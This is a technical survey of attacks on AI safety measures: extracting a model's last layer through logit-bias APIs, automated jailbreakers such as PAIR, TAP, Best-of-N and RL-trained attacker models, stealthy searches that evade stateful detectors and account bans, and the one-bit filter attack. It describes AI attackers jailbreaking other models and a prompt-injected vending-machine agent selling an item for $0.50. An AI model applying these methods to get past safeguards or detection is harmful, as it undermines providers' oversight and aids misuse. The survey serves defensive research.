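W is a table of weights with one row per token and h columns, where h is the model's width. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, every list of 100,000 logits is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 columns. An attacker who collects the logits for enough different prompts will find that, after the first 4,096 lists, each new list is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The number of lists collected before this happens is the width, and together the lists reveal W up to an unknown transformation of its columns.

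No major API returned all the logits, but in early 2024 some returned the log-probabilities of the top five tokens and let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, next to the token R that would otherwise have come first. If B is the bias and y the log-probability that the API returns, then

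zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

Repeating this for every token in the vocabulary gives every logit relative to R. With OpenAI's permission, researchers extracted the last layer of two of its older models, ada (width 1,024) for $4 and babbage (width 2,048) for $12. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently estimated the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $1,000. They measured a width between 4,600 and 4,650 but guessed that the true value was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted answers would make the width look larger.

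In the knowledge tuple, stealing the last layer gives the attacker a detail of the architecture, f, and a small part of the weights, w. The attacker still lacks white-box access, because computing GCG's gradients requires every layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to reach the next one. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) argues that the obstacle is a limit on what the outputs can reveal about deeper layers, rather than the lack of a better technique.

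Probabilities can also leak attributes that the query didn't ask about. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that even the top 20 logits could predict many of these attributes better than chance.

### What the main APIs return in 2026

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. Hiding log-probabilities alone doesn't stop the attack, because an attacker who can still set biases can search for the bias that makes each token rank first. Carlini and colleagues' best version of this search took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when the API also returned log-probabilities. Removing the bias option blocks all the methods in both papers, but customers use it to ban words or restrict the format of replies.

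OpenAI's current API reference lists log-probabilities for the reply as optional and reasoning tokens only in encrypted form. Access to the log-probabilities varies by model. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a forum thread from spring 2026, developers tested several GPT-5 models with reasoning turned off. GPT-5.1 returned up to five candidates for each token. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the chosen token but gave a server error when asked for two or more candidates, although one developer later got 20 from GPT-5.4. With reasoning turned on, the expected result was an error message that such models don't support log-probabilities. These tests came before GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI now recommends for most reasoning tasks.

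An attacker learns more from seeing several candidate tokens than from seeing only the chosen one. When a model refuses, the probability of the chosen token shows how firm the refusal was, but the attacker needs a list of alternatives to tell whether an agreeing opening was nearly as likely.

Anthropic no longer returns Claude's raw reasoning through its API. Customers get either a summary or an empty field, and the empty field is the default on many models. According to Anthropic's 2025 *extended thinking* guide, Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary written by a different model. For some accounts, Anthropic now also rejects requests that keep an encrypted block of reasoning after the customer has changed the conversation before it.

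There is less evidence about Google. A reply in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, states that Gemini doesn't return log-probabilities through its OpenAI-compatible interface. The question was about the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the reply doesn't cover Google's own interface.

As developers note in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss gives full access to its reasoning, while its hosted models offer summaries.

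### The price of withholding information

Ordinary customers use the same information as attackers. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer describes using log-probabilities to judge how confident a model is when it assigns labels, but the API returned none when the developer also required a fixed reply format. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, others asked for another way to measure confidence because OpenAI's reasoning models had not supplied log-probabilities since o1-preview.

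Hidden reasoning also makes bills harder to check. AWS's *Extended thinking* guide says that customers who use Claude through Amazon pay for all the reasoning tokens, not just the summary they see, so the billed token count won't match the visible one. The guide describes the summaries as a way to prevent misuse.

If providers restrict what their APIs return, auditors lose a way to find out which model is running. According to Finlayson and colleagues, the set of logits a model can produce works as a signature. If the logits for a fixed prompt change but the signature doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the signature changes too, the last layer is different. The test can also expose a company that sells an open-weight model under its own name, unless the company has retrained the model slightly. Finlayson and colleagues thought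 these benefits outweighed the harm to providers and advised against restricting APIs in response to their findings. They considered the theft of model details, but not how token probabilities help someone search for a jailbreak.

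## Automated iterative jailbreakers

Attackers who can see only a model's replies often leave the search for a jailbreak to a program, which repeats a simple loop:

1. The program proposes an input that might get the target to answer a particular harmful request.
2. The target replies.
3. A judge, usually another language model, scores how fully the reply meets the request.
4. The program proposes another input, and stops when the judge reports a success or the query budget runs out.

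Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Red-TTT*, describe such attacks in a notation that, slightly simplified, gives

xᵢ ~ π(r, hᵢ₋₁), yᵢ = V(xᵢ), sᵢ = J(r, yᵢ)

In round i, the attacking program π uses hᵢ₋₁, its record of earlier rounds, to draw an input xᵢ for the request r. The target V returns the reply yᵢ, and the judge J gives that reply the score sᵢ. The program π includes the attacker's prior knowledge, while h includes what the attacker has learned from this target.

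*SoK* classifies three of the best-known methods, PAIR, TAP and Best-of-N, as black-box attacks that use feedback. But the methods start with very different knowledge, and Best-of-N uses feedback only to decide when to stop.

### Attacker models that read the replies

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, which uses one language model to attack another. The attacker model starts with a harmful request, general instructions and a few worked examples. After each failure, the attacker also receives its last prompt, the target's full reply and a judge's score. The target sees only the current prompt. PAIR runs 30 separate searches of up to three rounds each, so it sends the target at most 90 queries per harmful request.

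With the open model Mixtral as the attacker, PAIR jailbroke Vicuna on 88% of 100 requests, Gemini Pro on 73% and GPT-4 on 48%. It jailbroke Llama 2 on 4% and Claude Instant 1.2 on 3%, and never succeeded on Claude 2.1. Successful attacks took an average of 10 queries on Vicuna and 23.7 on GPT-4.

These averages leave out the failures, each of which used all 90 queries. With the 52 failed attacks on GPT-4 included, PAIR sent about 121 queries per success. For Claude Instant, including the failures raises the average from 13.7 queries per success to about 2,900.

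The choice of judge also affected the results. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 replies. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, 88% of the time, but counted 16% of the harmless replies as jailbreaks. The filter model Llama Guard counted only 7% of them as jailbreaks, so Chao and colleagues chose it, although it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. PAIR may therefore have succeeded more often than reported, and some searches probably continued after Llama Guard missed a success.

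*Tree of Attacks* (2023) extends PAIR with a method called TAP. In each round, the attacker model writes four variations of every prompt it has kept. An evaluator model discards variations that have drifted from the original request before they reach the target model, which saves queries. It then scores the target's replies to the rest from 1 to 10, where only a 10 counts as a success, and keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts for the next round.

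TAP used Vicuna as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator. Its success rate over 50 requests was 90% on GPT-4 (with an average of 28.8 queries), 94% on GPT-4o (16.2 queries) and 60% on Claude 3 Opus (116.2 queries). Llama 2 again resisted 96% of the attacks. When the attacker wrote only one variation of each prompt instead of several, success on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%.

### Repetition with random variation

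Best-of-N (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*) doesn't need an attacker model. It randomly alters the characters in a harmful request and sends new versions until one works. The target's replies don't influence the next version, so the history h stays empty.

"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" tested 159 requests, with up to 10,000 versions of each. GPT-4o graded the replies, and the researchers checked apparent successes by hand. Partial answers counted as successes if the information was relevant to the request. The attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o, 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when asked once with the original wording, and 41% within 100 versions.

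The attack relies partly on the randomness of the target's replies. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful version of a request again, it worked only about 20% of the time. But random changes to the text still worked much better than sending the unaltered request 500 times.

Let S be the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within N versions. Hughes and colleagues found that it roughly follows a power law:

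−ln S = a N^(−b)

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the results at 100 and 10,000 versions give a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28. The curve passes 60% at about 1,000 versions but reaches 90% only at roughly 200,000. Hughes and colleagues also fitted curves to the first 1,000 versions and used them to predict the results at 10,000. For text, the predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average.

Success rises this slowly because some requests are much harder than others. If one request has a 10% chance of success per attempt and another has a 0.01% chance, 100 attempts will almost certainly succeed on the first but have only a 1% chance of succeeding on the second. Once the easy requests have succeeded, only the hard ones remain.

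*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law and suggests that a faster rise reported at very large N may result from the limited number of requests in the test collections. Extrapolating from 10,000 versions to 200,000 is therefore risky.

A large N can also overstate how much an attacker tried. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that the attempts have to differ from one another. An attacker who sends the same prompt 100 times to a target that always gives the same reply has made one attempt. The paper recommends reporting the number of distinct replies the attack received as a share of N.

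### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning improves π before the attack begins, by rewarding an attacker model for successful practice attacks.

In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), one AI agent learned to jailbreak another. On very difficult tasks that it had not seen in training, its success rate rose from 1.7% to 67.0%. On the tasks it solved, the expected number of attempts before the first success fell from 52.3 to 1.3. The 1.3 doesn't include the attempts made during training, when the attacker did much of its searching.

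Skills an attacker learns this way may not carry over to new kinds of goals. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B. Its success rate rose from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goals used in training, but only from 21% to 29% on others.

OpenAI used far more computing power to train GPT-Red, an attacker model that specializes in prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the target reads. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) started with GPT-5.5 and trained it against a group of models that were learning to resist its attacks. In early experiments with a single opponent, the attacker often settled on a narrow range of attacks. With nine opponents, it found attacks suited to each, which did not always work on the others.

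GPT-Red also gets more information than most customers of a served model do. It receives the user's latest message and the document where it can place its attack. After a query, it sometimes receives everything the target did, often with token probabilities. Wallace and colleagues call this black-box access because the attacker doesn't have the weights.

In one test, GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real agent. It achieved all three of its goals, including ordering an expensive item and offering it for $0.50. GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-Red's average success rate against it was below 4% in prompt-injection scenarios kept out of that training. The test left out OpenAI's other safeguards, but GPT-5.6 may do less well against an attacker whose methods it wasn't trained on.

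Hu and colleagues train the attacker during the attack. After each batch of attempts, their method adjusts a small set of extra weights in a 7-billion-parameter model, and it resets them before the next request. The judge gives partial credit because the model would learn nothing from a batch of failed attempts if they were scored only as success or failure. With 120 queries per request, this method succeeded 72.4% of the time on average across four targets and three versions of the attacker, one of which already had jailbreak training. The same attackers succeeded 55.9% of the time when they wrote 120 independent prompts with fixed weights.

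### Reasoning models as attackers

Some models can plan an attack without special training. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, gave four reasoning models general written instructions and let each hold ten-turn conversations with nine targets. Unlike in PAIR, the target saw the whole conversation. Three models rated the replies from 0 to 5, and two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, were also among the targets. Hagendorff and colleagues counted only a 5 as a success, the score for guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow.

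The study's headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests received the top score at least once. But each request was tried in 36 ten-turn conversations, one for every pair of attacker and target. When results are separated by target but still combine all four attackers, the success rate ranges from 2.86% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 90% for DeepSeek-V3, with GPT-4o at 61%.

To test whether reasoning mattered, Hagendorff and colleagues gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before it answers. Only 4 of 900 replies to it (0.4%) received the top score, compared with 2.3% to 7.9% in the main experiment, depending on the topic. But reasoning alone was not enough. Qwen3 235B succeeded on only 13% of requests across all nine targets, partly because it revealed its plans to them.

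### The attacker's ability relative to the target's

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models using PAIR, TAP and two other methods, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 requests. The researchers first fine-tuned the attacker models to stop them from refusing to take part. Such refusals may have affected Chao and colleagues' results, in which GPT-3.5 was the least successful of three attackers despite being the largest.

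Panfilov and colleagues measured ability by the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They converted each score p to logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) and subtracted the target's value from the attacker's to get the gap δ. For a typical target, they found

logit(success rate) = 1.73δ − 0.79

By this formula, an attacker succeeds on about 31% of requests when it and the target have the same score. The success rate is about 68% if the attacker scores 80% and the target 62%, and about 9% if the scores are reversed.

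Four early Llama models resisted strong attackers much better than the formula predicts, probably because of their safety training. More capable targets may also have had more safety training, and developers rarely disclose how much, so the trend doesn't show that capability alone protects a model.

Special training can also make a weak model a much better attacker than its test score suggests. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey with later updates, describes trained attackers with 1 billion parameters that jailbroke much larger models. Without such training, a small attacker can still do well if it has enough attempts and a good method. Hu and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model with no training as an attacker against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a far more capable model. It succeeded on 27% of requests by writing independent prompts and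 on 56% with a published method for rewriting requests. Both results are for 120 attempts instead of 25, and Panfilov and colleagues had not tested the rewriting method.

Panfilov and colleagues also predict that human attackers will become less successful as models overtake them. But their four automated attacks don't cover everything people do. Human attackers can apply what they learn from one request to the next, while these attacks start over with each one.

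### Query counts from 2005 to 2026

| Attack | Target | Feedback | Prior knowledge | Goal | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam search, 2005 | Naive Bayes filter | Blocked or not | 1,000 common words and a message that gets through | One message with few changes | 25,000 (median of successful runs) |
| Good-word search, 2005 | Naive Bayes filter | Blocked or not | A dictionary | Words that disguise many messages | 3,083 |
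| GCG, 2023 | Vicuna and Llama 2 | Loss and gradients | The target's weights | One harmful answer | About 256,000 (fixed budget) |
| PAIR, 2023 | GPT-4 | Reply and score | A language model and worked examples | One harmful answer | 23.7 (mean of successes, 48% success) |
| TAP, 2023 | GPT-4 | Reply and score | A language model | One harmful answer | 28.8 (mean of all runs, 90% success) |
| Best-of-N, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Success or failure | Ways to vary text at random | One harmful answer, even if partial | Up to 10,000 (78% success) |
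| Reasoning models, 2025 | GPT-4o | Whole conversation | Four reasoning models and general instructions | One answer with the top harm score | Up to 40 turns in four conversations (61% success) |
| TriageFuzz, 2026 | GPT-4o | Replies | An open-weight surrogate | One harmful answer | Up to 25 (84% success) |
| Red-TTT, 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Replies and detailed scores | A small language model, with jailbreak training in one version of three | One harmful answer | 120 (64% success) |

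These attacks can't be ranked by their query counts because most of the language-model attacks start again for every request, whereas a universal jailbreak takes many queries to find but then works many times. Suppose one method takes 24 queries per request, and another takes 25,000 to find a universal jailbreak and one query for each use. The first method takes fewer queries in total for up to 1,086 requests, and the second takes fewer after that.

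The counts also measure different things, because the PAIR figure averages only successful attacks, while the TAP figure includes failures. *Tree of Attacks* reports an average of 60 queries for PAIR on Llama 2, where PAIR never succeeded. Chao and colleagues' method would give no average in that case. None of the counts includes queries made while training an attacker, or calls to the attacker and judge models.

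Success rates depend heavily on the requests and the judge. *Tree of Attacks* lists a 54% success rate for GCG on Llama 2, taken from an earlier version of Chao and colleagues' paper. The later version used different requests and Llama Guard as the judge, and it reports 2% for the same query budget. For this reason, Hagendorff and colleagues decline to compare their success rate with those of other studies.

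### Why some attacks need so few queries

Even with these differences in counting, 20 or 30 queries is far fewer than the 25,000 that Lowd and Meek's spammer typically needed. The difference is partly due to the goal, since the spammer used most of the queries to remove unnecessary changes, whereas PAIR stops at the first success, however awkward the prompt. An easier goal also saved queries in Lowd and Meek's search for good words, where finding the first ones took about a twentieth as many queries as finding the best. But even that easier search took about 130 times as many queries as PAIR averaged for GPT-4, so the goal can't be the whole explanation.

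An attacker model also learns from its training text how people phrase and disguise requests, and that text may have included published jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues found that PAIR was most likely to succeed in the first or second round of a search, before it had received much feedback. In Wallace and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 never queried the target, yet its prompt injections were about as successful as those of human attackers. The clearest evidence is the drop from 52.3 attempts to 1.3 in *David vs. Goliath*, which resulted from training the attacker. An open-weight surrogate can supply similar information. Chen and colleagues report that TriageFuzz, which uses one, reached a 90% success rate with over 70% fewer queries than competing methods.

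But an attacker doesn't always need such knowledge. Best-of-N succeeded on about half of the requests to GPT-4o within 100 versions, which shows that blind variation can succeed fairly quickly against some targets. PAIR succeeded on about half of the requests to GPT-4 within 90 queries, but this doesn't show that the methods are equally good, because the two tests used different requests and judges, and only Hughes and colleagues said they accepted partial answers.

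The evidence on whether informative replies reduce the number of queries an attacker needs is mixed. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker model without refusal training succeeded more often when it could revise each attack after seeing the result than when it made the same number of independent attempts. This advantage grew with the number of queries. Hu and colleagues found the opposite for PAIR and TAP with small attacker models, which succeeded 14% and 15% of the time on average, compared with 56% for independent prompts. Training the attacker models on the scored replies raised their success rate to 72%. The replies therefore contained useful information, but these models apparently couldn't use it without this training.

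Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable judges were better at choosing the most promising prompt, but the attacker's success over 25 attempts hardly changed. An attacker who sees only flags, as in the 2026 attack on deployed filters, has no text to learn from.

Weak targets explain much of the remaining difference. With the same attacker and budget, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests to Vicuna and none to Claude 2.1, so its low query counts come mainly from models that were easy to jailbreak. Newer models are not always harder to jailbreak. Claude 2.1 dates from 2023, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, answered 64% of harmful requests within 120 queries.

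## The cost of queries and the risk of detection

Two attackers who know the same things about a model and need the same number of queries can still differ in money, time, skill and the number of accounts they control. Lowd and Meek's spammer typically needed 25,000 queries with a list of 1,000 common words. A person typing one test message a minute without a break would take 17 days to send that many, while a program could send them in an afternoon. If the email provider closes an account after ten blocked messages, both would need a supply of new accounts to finish.

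### Flagged and unflagged queries

A raw query count also treats every query as equally expensive. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is wrong for systems whose purpose is to catch bad content. Uploading a holiday photo to a social network costs almost nothing, but uploading one that the nudity filter flags can get the account suspended. They therefore define the cost of an attack as

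cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Every query has a small base cost c₀, and each flagged query adds a much larger cost c_flagged. In tests of five existing attacks on an image classifier, between 50% and 84% of the queries were flagged.

They then tested one of these attacks, RayS, and a stealthier version of it on a commercial nudity filter. Meta's rules imposed a one-day restriction after seven violations, so they assumed that the attacker could use each account for seven flagged queries:

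| Attack | All queries | Flagged queries | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 225 | 172 | 25 |
| Stealthy RayS | 311 | 79 | 12 |

RayS looks cheaper by raw count but needs twice as many accounts.

The stealthy version triggers fewer flags because it searches differently for the filter's decision boundary. Suppose the boundary lies somewhere among 1,000 positions between an image that gets through and one that doesn't. Binary search finds it in about 10 queries, and the filter flags about half of them. An attacker who starts at the permitted end and moves one position at a time may need hundreds of queries, but the filter flags only the last one.

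Making more queries overall to have fewer flagged isn't always worthwhile. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an unflagged one. Their stealthy version of another attack, HopSkipJump, lowered the number of flagged queries from about 950 to 610 but raised the total from under 2,000 to over a million. By these figures, the stealthy version is worthwhile only if a flagged query costs more than about 3,300 times as much as an unflagged one. At Twitter's limit of 2,400 posts a day, one account would also need more than a year to make a million queries.

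*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticizes the stealthy attacks for ignoring the cost of unflagged queries and proposes attacks that account for the cost of both flagged and unflagged queries. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender.

Knowledge of the target can reduce the number of flagged queries as well as the total number of queries. If an attacker develops a jailbreak on a surrogate model, the failed attempts happen on the attacker's own computer, where the provider can't see them. Debenedetti and colleagues call such transfer attacks perfectly stealthy, though less likely to succeed. An attacker who trains the surrogate on the target's answers loses part of this advantage, because the training set has to include inputs that the target flags.

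### Defences that examine a user's history

Banning an account after a fixed number of flags is the simplest defence that uses a customer's history. A provider can also look for signs of a search in the queries themselves, including those that the filter lets through. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, observed that attackers send image classifiers long runs of nearly identical images. Their detector keeps a compressed record of each account's recent queries and measures the average distance between a new image and the most similar earlier ones. The provider cancels the account if this distance is too small.

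Chen and colleagues measure the strength of this defence by the number of accounts an attacker has to create, since the attacker loses one with each detection. They set the detector to flag 0.1% of ordinary images. At that rate, a service that receives a million ordinary queries a day would get about 1,000 false alarms, and they acknowledge that a real service might need a lower rate.

The detector treats 10,000 queries from one account very differently from ten queries from each of 1,000 accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) points out that an attacker with many accounts can keep going. Its defence compares each query with recent queries from all customers and rejects any that are too similar, so opening new accounts doesn't help. Its developers cleared the shared record once a day and estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to finish the fastest attack.

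These results did not hold against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) tested four history-based defences, including Blacklight and the 2019 detector. With the defences active, the best adaptive attacks raised the success rate from close to 0% to almost 100% on several datasets. Rejections and bans gave the attacker information about which queries the defences treated as similar.

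According to *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), comparing queries one pair at a time also causes false alarms, because harmless queries can be unexpectedly similar. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a detector that looks for accounts sending many inputs near the classifier's boundary between two labels. This detector also works account by account, so an attacker can divide the queries among several accounts.

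Such defences can still increase the resources an attack requires. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) cites one that forced attackers to create as many as 65 accounts to copy a single model.

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers. Similarity between queries may be a weaker sign of attack on a language model, because a developer testing an application can send thousands of prompts that differ by only a few words. A provider's query records also cannot reveal the preparation an attacker does on a surrogate model.

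### The one-bit attack of 2026

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an attack on the filters of two leading services. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, used only one bit of information per query, which was whether the filter had flagged it. One target was Constitutional Classifiers, the filter models that Anthropic uses to screen requests and responses, and the other was OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5. The attack produced a universal jailbreak for each, which they tested on questions about biological weapons and similar misuse that had played no part in the search:

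| | Anthropic's filters on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OpenAI's input filter on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of queries | $330 | $210 |
| Average score of responses without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5%, or 68% with follow-up techniques such as prompting again | 75.6% |

The score measures how many of the expected technical details a response contained, and the averages leave out empty responses.

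The number of queries is of the same order as the 261,000 that Lowd and Meek's spammer, who also learned one bit from each query, typically needed to search a full dictionary. Each query cost about a twentieth of a cent on Anthropic's service and half that on OpenAI's, so an attacker could afford hundreds of thousands.

Whether this was a black-box attack depends on what counts as the target. Davies and colleagues had no access to the filters' parameters, gradients or scores, and they didn't start from an existing jailbreak for the filters. In Biggio and Roli's terms, they had zero knowledge of the filters. But a harmful request also has to get past the main model's refusal training, and for that they used a jailbreak people had already found. They point out that human attackers routinely get past refusal training but have much more trouble with separate filters. The automated search therefore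 solved the harder part of the problem but did not break the complete service from scratch.

Two of the other advantages did not depend on knowledge of the target. The researchers used accounts that the providers had exempted from bans, and they spent months developing the method. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned. They also had experienced engineers try to implement the attack from the published description, and concluded that success would take substantial further research. An ordinary customer would get the same one bit per query but might lack both the accounts and the skill to use it.

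### Human attacks on Constitutional Classifiers

Davies and colleagues describe a public test of an earlier version of Anthropic's filters, in which participants spent about 3,700 hours over seven days and held more than 300,000 chats. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Four participants got harmful answers to the eight target questions, but only one found a fully universal jailbreak.

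The automated attack used about twice as many queries as the participants had chats, and each approach produced one universal jailbreak. By this rough comparison, the program was no more efficient per query than the participants, but it needed little human labour once it was built. At an illustrative wage of $30 an hour, the participants' time would be worth $111,000, compared with $330 for the automated queries.

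The comparison has limits, because the participants could read full replies but had to get past the main model, and a chat can contain several queries. The $330 also leaves out the months of development, which would add roughly 1,000 hours if they came to six person-months. But Davies and colleagues didn't have to repeat all that work for the second target, whereas a human attacker who moves to a new filter may have to redo much of the search.

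### How many accounts the attack would need

The following sum is only an illustration of how bans would change the cost. Suppose that the filter flags half of the 660,000 queries and that the provider closes an account after 100 flags:

accounts = queries × share flagged / flags per account = 660,000 × 0.5 / 100 = 3,300

Each account would then send about 200 queries, costing 10 cents, before the provider closed it. If a new account cost the attacker $2, the 3,300 accounts needed would cost $6,600, or 20 times as much as the queries. This result depends heavily on the number of flags the provider allows and the share of queries the filter flags. If the provider closed accounts after 10 flags, the attacker would need 33,000 accounts. If the filter flagged only a tenth of the queries and the limit stayed at 100 flags, the attacker would need 660.

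The sum also assumes that the provider treats the accounts as unrelated customers. A provider that examined them together would notice thousands of new accounts sending similar text, and once it linked them, it could close the rest before they reached the limit. Davies and colleagues recommend monitoring across many interactions because they think a filter that checks each one separately can't fully prevent the attack.

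A provider is most likely to notice such an attack while the attacker is still searching for a jailbreak. Once the attacker has a universal jailbreak, they can use it from a new account and trigger few flags, or give it to someone who has never searched for one. Bans therefore hinder finding a jailbreak much more than using it.

### Robustness in dollars

FAR.AI's leaderboard measures robustness by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, started with 67 techniques, most of them from public sources, such as role-play, false claims of authority and encoded text. They combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced attacker chose another 500 combinations by hand. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in any one of five domains. These were the results in July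 2026:

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost per jailbreak in the random search | $58 | $278 | None found | None found |
| Stricter estimate, by domain, without biology | $102 to $206 | $307 to $581 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

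The expert's attacks were 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal against Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert had no inside information about either model and did not tailor the attacks to them. The difference came from the expert's experience of which techniques tend to work on language models in general. The tuple has no entry for this kind of knowledge because it isn't about a particular target.

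The average cost is the total spent on the search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The stricter estimate is for an attacker who needs only one. They try each combination on eight requests, discard it if it fails on more than half, and confirm the rest on about 100 requests. The estimate also counts similar jailbreaks as partial duplicates, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find than ten separate ideas. On this estimate, Gemini 3.1 Pro costs slightly more than the $300 in FAR.AI's headline, but the models rank in the same order.

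Neither search produced a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, and the cost estimates include none for the other three models either. The Grok 4.5 result contradicts the statement in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested.

The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen attacks succeeds, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all such attacks would. Timm and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend if a universal jailbreak exists. They give the same figure for Grok 4.5 in biology as for the two stronger models in every domain, so it depends on the size of the search and can't be used to rank models for which the search found nothing.

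All these estimates are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools and knows the public techniques but doesn't adapt the attack to the target's answers. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive searches, including GCG and AISI's one-bit attack, because they cost too much to run across so many requests. A bound of $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 is therefore compatible with AISI's $330 for the filters on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model attacked with a different method. Neither figure includes the cost of replacing banned accounts.

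### Robustness in hours

AISI has also measured how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart, both tested on requests for help with biological misuse. The experts needed 10 minutes for the older model and more than seven hours for the newer one. By the time of the report, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

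Much of the difference came from what the testers already knew. They broke the older model with a publicly known attack but had to develop a new one for the newer model. They spent the ten minutes finding and applying an existing attack, and a tester who had never seen it might have needed much longer.

The figures also vary with the kind of request and the provider. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the same month, Davies reported that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across providers, recent models took between about 30 minutes and five hours. AISI attributes these differences mainly to how much each developer invests in safeguards, and found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. It also found that open-weight models were quick to jailbreak.

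Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". It is based on a team of specialists with two years of practice who have worked with several developers on their safeguards. AISI expects a novice to take far longer. The specialists also get better, so seven hours in 2025 may represent a harder problem than seven hours in 2023. Attack time also doesn't show how many queries the testers sent or how many accounts an ordinary attacker would have lost.

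### Success rates for current models

The most recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on which the AI security company Gray Swan publishes the chance that a single attempt at a jailbreak succeeds. It listed these results for models tested in November 2026:

| Model | Requests about chemical weapons | Requests about biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
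| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 2.9% chance of success on each would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts. Real attempts are not independent because some requests are much harder than others, as Hughes and colleagues found with Best-of-N. These rates also can't be converted into FAR.AI's dollar figures, because one success isn't a universal jailbreak.

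Gray Swan collects attacks through public competitions and uses them in its tests. The tests therefore measure how well a model withstands existing attacks, with only one attempt allowed. They don't measure what an attacker could achieve by studying that model for a week.

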